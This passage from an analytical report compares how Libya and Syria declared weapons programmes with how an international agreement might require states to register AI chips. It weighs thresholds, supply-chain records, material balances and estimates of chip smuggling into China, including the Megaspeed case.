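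Kelley writes that Western intelligence agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the network. In October 2003 they arranged the interception of the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya therefore knew that others could compare its account with the seller's. The IAEA also made this comparison, interviewing people connected with the network and tracing equipment through several countries. By then it also had its own centrifuge experts, through its work in Iraq.

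Libya also handed over drawings and instructions for building a bomb, which the agencies had not known about. This is better evidence of sincerity than anything in its declaration that matched existing intelligence, because a state trying to disclose as little as possible will admit only what others already know. The IAEA had only two experts who could investigate the design, both inspectors from nuclear-weapon states with the necessary clearances. They studied the drawings and then looked for signs that Libya could have built the device.

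In September 2008 the IAEA reported that it had no outstanding questions beyond routine safeguards, less than five years after the announcement.

Libya's chemical declaration proved less complete. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities declared more mustard agent and some artillery shells that the old government had left out. Gaddafi's government had apparently withheld part of its chemical programme while being open about another programme during the same period of cooperation. Inspectors had no foreign supplier's records for the chemical stock, which may partly explain why nobody noticed the omissions.

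### Syria: amendments without an end

Syria denied having chemical weapons until 2013. That September, weeks after a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention, helped Syria prepare its initial declaration, submitted on 23 October. Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, one of which it added later. The OPCW eventually verified that all of the declared chemicals and facilities had been destroyed.

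The declaration at first seemed accurate to outsiders. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Canada's partners had compared it with intelligence and considered it "pretty accurate", though they wanted more detail on some points (openparliament.ca).

In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look into the gaps in Syria's declaration. Syria said that original documents often did not exist or that it could not obtain them, so the team had to rely on other evidence. According to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*, the team held more than 150 technical meetings and 70 interviews, made more than 40 site visits and took over 160 samples.

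This led Syria to declare more. By September 2023, according to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. It added a production facility, four research and development facilities, research on five more chemical warfare agents and several thousand munitions. One of the additions was the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state body central to the programme. An expert quoted in Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares More Chemical Facilities* said that the production facility and one of the research sites had been for ricin, a poison made from castor beans.

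The OPCW also counts the issues that its team has raised:

| OPCW report | Raised | Resolved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| May 2026 | 26 | 7 | 19 |

The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) reports 20 amendments by October 2024. It also lists 26 issues as unresolved at that time, but 26 seems to be the total number raised.

In 2023, the open issues included the fate of several hundred tonnes of agents and precursors (the chemicals used to make them) and several thousand large munitions, which the OPCW could not verify. By itself, this was the same kind of gap as in Iraq, and Syria could have destroyed the weapons without keeping records. But the OPCW (2024) also reported that samples from 2019 to 2023 contained unexpected signs of undeclared research, production or filling of weapons. Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons, and Fernando Arias, then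 the OPCW's director-general, pointed out in *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW* (2024) that a state can only use weapons it possesses.

That argument is stronger for sarin than for chlorine, which has many ordinary uses. But the sarin used in 2017 might have been made after the 2013 declaration. Syria was breaking the convention either way, but only sarin or ingredients held back in 2013 would count as an evasion reserve.

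Inspectors had a legal right to immediate access to any place in Syria, but Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert from April 2021, and there were no full consultations after February 2021. The OPCW's director-general later said the organisation had had no permanent staff in the country since 2022.

### After the government fell

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in from March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, says over 100 locations may have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. The New Arab's *More than 100 of Assad's chemical weapons sites remain in Syria* (2025) reports that this figure drew on outside researchers and non-profits.

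Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations by May 2026. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. That month, a team found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News report.

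The UN report is premature in saying that the discovery closes a long-standing gap in Syria's accounting. The OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, and 19 issues were open, the same number as in December 2024. Inspectors had found weapons but had not formally closed any issues in about seventeen months. At their pace so far, they would need nearly five more years to visit the remaining 80 or so locations. The OPCW (2026) has begun to reassess the whole programme and draw up a new inventory.

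The work has remained difficult despite Syria's cooperation. Fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks in March 2026. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. A government that is willing to declare everything may still not know what it has, or may be unable to guard it.

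Syria has nevertheless begun destroying the weapons. In August the OPCW verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026), the first such effort since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). By October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, the state news agency reported in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). Syria destroyed a first chemical missile in November, according to the same agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

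### Cooperation, records and outside information

| State | What it left out | How it came to light | Time to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq (nuclear) | Three enrichment programmes, bomb design | Intelligence, surprise inspections, a defector | 6½ years |
| Libya (nuclear) | Uranium imports, centrifuges, bomb drawings | Intelligence on the supplier, then disclosure | Under 5 years |
| Syria (chemical) | Facilities, agents, thousands of munitions | Questions and samples, then a new government | Still open after 13 years |

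All three cases were uncovered, so they cannot show how often states omit something without being caught. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one inspection power. For example, Iraq had lost a war, and Libya had a small programme bought mostly from abroad.

Strong access rights did not produce a complete declaration. Iraq held back its bomb plans for four years despite the most intrusive inspections anyone had attempted, and Syria withheld a visa. Access helped most when inspectors also had a specific place to inspect, and that information usually came from outside sources such as satellite images, a defector, a supplier or a successor government. Syria's amendments are a partial exception, since the OPCW's team got many of them by questioning Syrian experts and sampling sites. But the team's ten years of work did not lead it to the bombs and rockets that inspectors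 found in 2026.

Missing records are harder to interpret. Iraq and Syria both told inspectors that they could not document what had happened to their weapons. Iraq turned out to have destroyed nearly all of them, while Syria still had some, so missing records alone could not show whether a country was hiding weapons. Evidence that did not depend on Syria's paperwork, above all the continued use of sarin, distinguished its case from Iraq's.

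## What would a state have to declare about its AI chips, and how do chips differ from uranium?

No treaty in force requires states to declare their AI chips, so the available designs for such declarations come from research proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, contains a full draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large-scale AI training, and a technical body would keep a register of AI chips and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

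Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have organisations declare the large clusters they own and how they use them. Verifiers would check that the declarations are correct and complete, a test borrowed from the IAEA.

### What the list would contain

The register in Scher and colleagues' draft gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers "where available", and the links between them. States would submit it within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It does not name the owner, but the chip registry that Scher and Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) would. An entry that combines these fields and also covers chips that are not running might look like this, with invented details:

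- Installed: 2,048 H100s, with serial numbers
- Owner: a leasing company
- Operator: a cloud company
- Site: address, building and hall
- Network links: one network for all 2,048 chips, and a fast line to a second site
- Not running: 40 spares in a storeroom and 25 failed chips
- In transit: 64 chips on their way from the manufacturer

The total is 2,177 chips. Each chip's model determines how many H100-equivalents it adds. The serial number lets inspectors check that they are not counting the same chip at two sites, but a number on a label is easy to copy. H100s also contain a secret cryptographic key that could identify them remotely. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make another chip pass for the original, and they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a capable state.

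The register needs both owner and operator because they are often different companies. An owner may not know which hall its chips are in, and an operator has no reason to report chips that the owner keeps in a warehouse elsewhere. The site can also be sensitive, since some data centres run classified government networks. Baker and colleagues consider ownership less sensitive than use, because a list of clusters does not reveal a company's models or algorithms. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

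Network links determine whether chips can work together on one task, but technicians can change these links much faster than they can move the chips. An inspector who sees two unconnected rooms of chips in March therefore learns little about whether they will be connected in April.

Switched-off chips are easy to omit, by mistake or on purpose, because they do no work and draw no power. Chips in transit can be counted twice or not at all, depending on when the sender and the receiver update their lists. The IAEA limits this problem by requiring each initial report to describe a state's stocks on a single date. Scher and colleagues set a deadline for the register but no common date for the count, although they would require 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer.

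They treat a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. They also suggest that governments buy up broken chips so that nobody quietly repairs them. Neither measure helps with chips that a state says it scrapped before the agreement. An honest state might have no evidence that it scrapped them, just as Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons in 1991.

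Scher and colleagues' register covers chips within a state's jurisdiction, so the host country would normally list a foreign company's chips. If the host has not joined the agreement, those chips may not be on any register. A laboratory can also rent 10,000 chips over the internet without possessing any. The draft deals with this by monitoring chips where they are, even if the customer is in a non-member state. This monitoring does not cover chips that a customer in a member state rents in a country outside the agreement.

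If a state makes its own chips, inspectors have no foreign seller's records to compare with its declaration. China, for example, has an emerging domestic supply chain. It is also unclear at what stage of production a state would have to start listing chips. A packaging plant makes an AI chip by joining a processor to stacks of fast memory, so a state could list every finished chip and still hold thousands of processors and memory stacks to assemble later. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring production from the first stage, but their register would not include parts that left the factory before monitoring began.

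### Which chips count

An unlisted cluster is an omission only if the agreement required the state to list it. Scher and colleagues set the limit very low, at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any set of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory is a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if a link faster than 25 gigabits per second connects them, or if they work on the same tasks.

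A state need not list two eight-chip H100 servers in one building, because they total exactly 16 chips, which is the limit. If it adds a third server, the total rises to 24 and it has to list them all. There is also a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, so the state would have to list ten chips as fast as an H100 with 140 gigabytes each, or 1,400 gigabytes in total. Boxed chips in a warehouse would also count, because being in the same place is enough.

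The limit is a compromise. Very few individuals own that many chips, and a banned training run on 16 H100s would be impractically slow. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, although Scher and colleagues think it might have to drop to eight.

Other proposals start much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list limits from several of them. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* above 10^18. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision that Scher and colleagues use, so these limits correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips and leave the exact number to policymakers. The same undeclared cluster can therefore be a breach under one proposal and perfectly legal under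 another:

| Undeclared cluster | Limit of 16 | Limit of about 100 | Limit of about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 H100s at a university | Omission | Outside scope | Outside scope |
| 800 H100s at a company | Omission | Omission | Outside scope |
| 5,000 H100s at a state laboratory | Omission | Omission | Omission |

If the declaration threshold were 1,000 H100s per site, a state could keep 900 at each of 40 sites, 36,000 in all, and have nothing to declare. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume as a pessimistic case that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small data centres too. Baker and colleagues would also count large collections of chips that one owner has spread over many sites. Inspectors would then need reliable information about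 ownership, because no single site would look unusual.

Scher and colleagues instead forbid states from splitting up clusters to avoid the limit, so whether an omission is a breach can depend on intent. Suppose a company has 16 H100s in each of 100 buildings. Inspectors would find the same chips whether the company had always kept them that way or had moved them there to avoid the register, but the state would be in breach only in the second case.

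The agreement also has to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in US export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centres. The United States had to revise its first version of those criteria. Graphics cards for video games are difficult to cover, because millions of people own them and cryptocurrency miners have shown that owners can pool their hardware. Scher and colleagues look at the capacity of the whole cluster rather than drawing a firm line, so a room full of gaming cards could count if someone could configure them for AI.

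### Consolidation in declared sites

Scher and colleagues would also require every covered cluster to be in a facility the state has declared. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, under private ownership, once they had the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would generally have to move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The rules might, for instance, require that inspectors can reach each facility within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

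Requiring a state to keep all its covered clusters in declared facilities makes an omission easier to recognise. Inspectors would still have to find an undeclared cluster, but 200 chips in an ordinary office building would be a breach even if they were on the register. If clusters could stay anywhere, inspectors would have to check each one they found against the register, and the state could blame a clerical error for any that were missing.

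Moving the chips creates risks, because they leave one place before they arrive at another. It would also take longer than the draft treaty allows. States must register and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, but under Scher and colleagues' own timetable, they would register clusters of 100 H100-equivalents by day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. By that estimate, even an honest state would submit an incomplete initial declaration. A later deadline for small clusters would be more realistic, and inspectors could then take a missing large cluster more seriously. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version but worry that it would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

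### Would inspectors have to search only once?

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of a chip agreement into three tasks: preventing forbidden uses of declared chips, tracking new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They argue that if tracking works, inspectors need to search for undeclared chips only when a state enters the agreement, because no new chips can reach an undeclared site afterwards.

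If every new chip goes into a monitored facility and none leaves, the hidden stock can only shrink as chips fail. That would be much better for inspectors than a stock that grows every year.

But if the limit is low, the tracking has to be extremely good. In an invented example, if factories made a million AI chips a year, each equal to an H100, and 0.1 per cent disappeared on the way to customers, 1,000 chips would go missing each year. That is enough for 58 clusters of 17, each just above Scher and colleagues' limit. If an agreement covered only clusters of 100,000 chips, it would take a century of such losses to build one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier as the limit falls, but they do not think that tracking fails at any particular cluster size.

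Old chips are a more basic problem for the claim. Scher and colleagues let owners keep sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside the register and ask states only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. After the agreement takes effect, someone could buy 50 sets of 16 and build a cluster equivalent to 800 H100s. This undeclared cluster would not have existed when the inspectors searched, and it could be built even if every new chip was tracked and no state made a false initial declaration. A register of every chip would make this harder, but they chose not to require one, partly because they expect there to be few loose chips.

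The limit may also change. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. If the coalition lowered its limit from 16 chips to eight in response, every set of nine to 16 would have to be on the register, and inspectors would have to search again for chips that had not needed to be registered before. The IAEA does not have this difficulty, because the amount of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction does not fall from year to year.

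Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. If people could pool these for serious AI work, unmonitored capacity would keep growing even with perfect tracking of AI chips. Secret factories are less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory for advanced chips is currently infeasible to build, and would in any case be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

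The search at entry might also miss something. Inspectors would then have to keep following up tips, defectors' accounts and odd documents for years, as they did in Iraq. So the claim holds for the growth of the hidden stock, under strict conditions, but inspectors can't use it to decide when to stop looking.

### Chips compared with nuclear material

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Harack and colleagues note that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than AI's other main ingredients, data and algorithms. Chip inspectors would still have to work quite differently from the nuclear inspectors who went to South Africa and North Korea.

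Chips are separate items, so counting them avoids the measurement error that affected South Africa's uranium accounts. Inspectors also need not check every chip. If a state declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). However, this tests only whether the declaration is correct, not whether it is complete, because the sample comes from the state's own list and cannot include a chip that the state left off.

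Chips leave few physical traces, which puts inspectors at a serious disadvantage. A chip leaves nothing in a room like the specks of plutonium that contradicted North Korea's account, and nothing in it decays at a known rate to show how long it ran. Scher and Thiergart write that AI chips are also hard to tell from other computers at a distance. If a state emptied an undeclared data centre a week before an inspection, the power lines and cooling equipment might show that computers had been there, but probably not which chips or how many.

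Chips have their clearest advantage over uranium in manufacturing, which a few companies dominate. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. South Africa and North Korea made their own bomb material, but most AI chips come from an outside company that knows what it sold, as Libya's centrifuges came from the Khan network. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, so its disputed status need not prevent verification of chip manufacturing there.

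Chips also go out of date, so a hidden stock should lose value as its chips fail and others buy faster ones. HEU hidden in 1991 would be just as usable today, whereas Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. But they would also let the coalition cap chip production, and if everyone else's chips improved more slowly as a result, a hidden cluster would stay competitive for longer. More efficient training methods would also let its owner do more with the same hardware.

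The number of chips in civilian hands makes verification harder. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, whereas there are tens of thousands of data centres, though only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of chips already in use. Some owners also have reasons to hide chips from their own government. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A government could therefore submit an incomplete list in good faith. Even South Africa apparently missed some of its HEU, and a state with millions of chips would almost certainly miss a few. Inspectors who found a few undeclared servers would therefore learn very little about whether the government was hiding a large cluster.

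Secrecy about customers makes it harder to verify that a declaration is complete. A cloud company has commercial reasons not to tell foreign inspectors who rents its chips, and an intelligence agency has reasons to stay off any customer list. South Africa refused to name its uranium suppliers, and chip owners at thousands of sites could likewise refuse to name their customers. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether an owner was protecting a customer or hiding chips held back to evade the agreement.

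## Can production and trade records show how many chips a state should have?

Inspectors could work out how many AI chips a state ought to have from records of what it made, bought and disposed of, then compare the result with its declaration. This is a material balance for a whole country:

- Expected stock = chips made at home + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − scrapped chips

Suppose, with invented figures in H100-equivalents, that a state made 300,000 chips, imported 500,000 legally and 50,000 illegally, exported 40,000 and scrapped 10,000. It should have 800,000. If it declares 760,000, inspectors have a gap of 40,000 to explain, but a 5 per cent error in the expected stock would account for it.

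The short history of AI chips makes the calculation easier. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Inspectors could start the balance in 2022 with an opening stock close to zero, whereas the IAEA had to go back to the 1970s in South Africa.

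### Records from the factory to the customer

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A factory makes processors on discs of silicon called wafers, and a packaging plant adds the fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory. A server maker installs the finished chips, and the servers may then go through a distributor and a reseller on the way to a data centre. Each step leaves its own records:

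| Record | Who keeps it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts (wafers entering production) | Chip factories, mainly TSMC | The most processors the factory could have made |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | How many processors received their memory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The most chips a packager could have finished |
| Sales | Designers such as Nvidia | Models, quantities and first buyers |
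| Server assembly | Companies such as Supermicro | Which chips went into which servers, and who bought them |
| Customs | Exporting and importing states | Value and route of each shipment |

Because different companies keep these records, a false figure in one is likely to conflict with another. Suppose a designer reports selling 1 million chips, each with one processor and six memory stacks. The factory made 60 good processors from each of 20,000 wafers, or 1.2 million in all. The extra 200,000 processors might be in storage. But if the memory makers delivered 7.2 million stacks and the packaging plant logged 1.2 million finished chips, then 200,000 chips are missing from the sales records or still in the designer's warehouse.

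Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a rough public version of this check. Epoch estimates how many chips were sold, calculates the wafers, packaging and memory needed to make them, and compares those amounts with analysts' estimates of supply. The data cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. All the inputs are outside estimates, whereas inspectors with access to the companies' books could use real counts.

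Customs records are a poorer guide to the number of chips. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that trade data classify goods by the finished product. An imported iPhone is recorded as a phone, with no count of the chips inside it. A server full of H100s is likewise recorded as a computer, so inspectors would have to guess its contents from its price.

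Sales records usually record quantities well, but they often stop at the first buyer, and every later sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that designers often don't sell directly to the company that will use the chips.

### How much of the world's stock can outsiders trace?

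Epoch publishes estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used them to judge how many chips someone might be hiding. They give a world total of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known small companies and some unknown.

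Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the unit is H100-equivalents. Epoch puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese customers' share of the world's computing capacity at just over 5 per cent, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The number of physical chips can be very different. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. By contrast, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal only about 126 H100s.

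According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the sales estimates come mainly from company revenue, average prices, and reports by analysts and the press. Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, with capital spending as a check. Neither step tracks individual chips. The estimates are fairly convincing for large public companies. For example, Epoch AI calculated that the cloud company CoreWeave should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 from the chips attributed to it, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

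The evidence on smaller owners is thinner, and in most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in the sales data, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch also leaves out Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. It estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents it does include were running by then, because chips take months to reach a data centre and start work. If a seller counts chips when they leave the factory and a state counts them when they are installed, the balance could show a large gap even if the state has hidden nothing.

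These totals are also out of date. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continued through 2026, the world's stock would exceed 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

### What an error of one per cent could hide

One per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000. That is roughly twice the capacity Epoch estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023. It is also enough for nearly 12,000 clusters of 17 H100s, each just above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. By the end of 2026, one per cent would be more than 500,000.

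An error of one per cent would be a very good result, as precise as the IAEA expects to be at a plutonium reprocessing plant. But the error in a world total may not be spread evenly among states. If only one state was hiding chips, all 200,000 could be there, even if that state owned only a twentieth of the world's stock.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the chips that Epoch could not, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The figure gives a useful sense of scale but is a weak limit, because it depends on a guess about how many more chips investigators could trace and takes the total of 20.2 million as exact. If the true total were 5 per cent higher, another million chips would be uncounted.

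### Smuggling as a test of the records

American export controls provide a test of these records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have had to get past the same invoices, customs forms and company checks that a treaty's inspectors would use. If the records were good enough to show how many chips a state should have, investigators should be able to estimate how many were smuggled into China.

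Production and trade records can give only an imprecise count of the chips a state should have. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) drew on six news outlets' reports of large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

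Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. One starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which gives nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts that figure because many allegations are unproved, and scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

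This rate largely determines the answer. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged smuggling really happened:

- If investigators detected 80 per cent: 150,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 190,000 in total
- If they detected 25 per cent: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000
- If they detected 10 per cent: 150,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5 million

The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dozens of dealers advertise them. Like CNAS, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports. The number of dealers and the sales per dealer are both very uncertain, and the assumed sales range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per dealer.

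| Estimate for 2024–25 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, from diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch, from dealers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and projected it forward. Epoch's two methods agree quite well, but they are not independent, because they share five cases and rely heavily on the same few newspapers. The combined range may be too narrow as a result.

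Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in the two years. This is probably Epoch's count of physical chips, which has a median of 466,000 and a range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Epoch's figure is easy to confuse with ChinaTalk's 452,000, which is in H100-equivalents.

The smuggling estimates can be put into a balance for China at the end of 2025. It ignores exports and scrapped chips, which Epoch does not estimate for China:

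- Bought officially or made at home: 1.12 million
- Smuggled: 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6 million)
- Expected stock: 1.78 million (1.41 to 2.72 million)

If China had declared 1.5 million chips, it could have slightly overstated its stock or left out 1.2 million chips, even if smuggling were the only source of error.

The errors are mostly in the trade records. Nvidia's sales figures include smuggled chips, because apparently legitimate companies bought them, so smuggling does not affect the world total. But the trade records show those chips in the wrong country. Smuggling would be more likely to be detected under a treaty that covered every country, since the chips missing from one country's balance should appear as a surplus in another's.

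### Two countries' accounts of one trade

Investigators can look for mismatches in trade records by comparing what one country says it exported with what the other says it imported. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

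In the largest American smuggling case, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price and mix of chips, the missing $3.2 billion would correspond to about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. That one route would account for over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling.

Such gaps can have innocent causes. Importers usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are sending them. If a Malaysian factory ships a server to Singapore and a dealer there sends it on to China, China may record an import from Malaysia that Malaysia never recorded as an export to China. The size of the gap is suspicious, but some of the servers may contain no AI chips, and the figures do not show which ones do.

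Taiwan's records are a third source on the same trade. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, in the first four months of 2025. If Malaysia exported few of them, most should be in Malaysian data centres, where someone could count them. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to an interview with Malaysia's trade minister reported by Fortune (2025).

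The comparison worked because China had no strong reason to falsify its import records. The exports broke American law, so the smugglers had to deceive the United States and its partners, but Chinese customs could record what arrived. Under a treaty, a state hiding a reserve of chips would have a reason to falsify its import records too.

Searches for individual shipments find far less. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the American non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade data from 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. Kondi counted only chips named in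 the documents, and says the findings almost certainly understate the total. The findings are more useful for showing how the trade works, because they identify buyers and routes.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes something like a chip balance for the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 missing.

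Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many were in those warehouses. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The missing chips may have been in storage all along, but the only count that supports this comes from Nvidia, which sold them. A published list of serial numbers and locations would let others check Nvidia's count.

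In another large case, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers, which Grunewald says would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Outsiders can compare purchases with the buyer's capacity to use them without seeing the buyer's books, and doing so might have raised questions before the chips left Thailand.

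New allegations can still considerably change the number of chips known to have been smuggled. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. Epoch's list of cases, which predates this allegation, contained about 157,000 chips. If the allegation is true and does not overlap with those cases, the known total is close to 400,000, not far below the 466,000 that Epoch estimated for detected and undetected smuggling together. Some overlap is likely because Megaspeed is on Epoch's list.

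The US Senate's banking committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026. (He is not related to Alice Huang.) Members of both parties pressed him about smuggling and the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had for years denied that there was evidence of smuggling. He told the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

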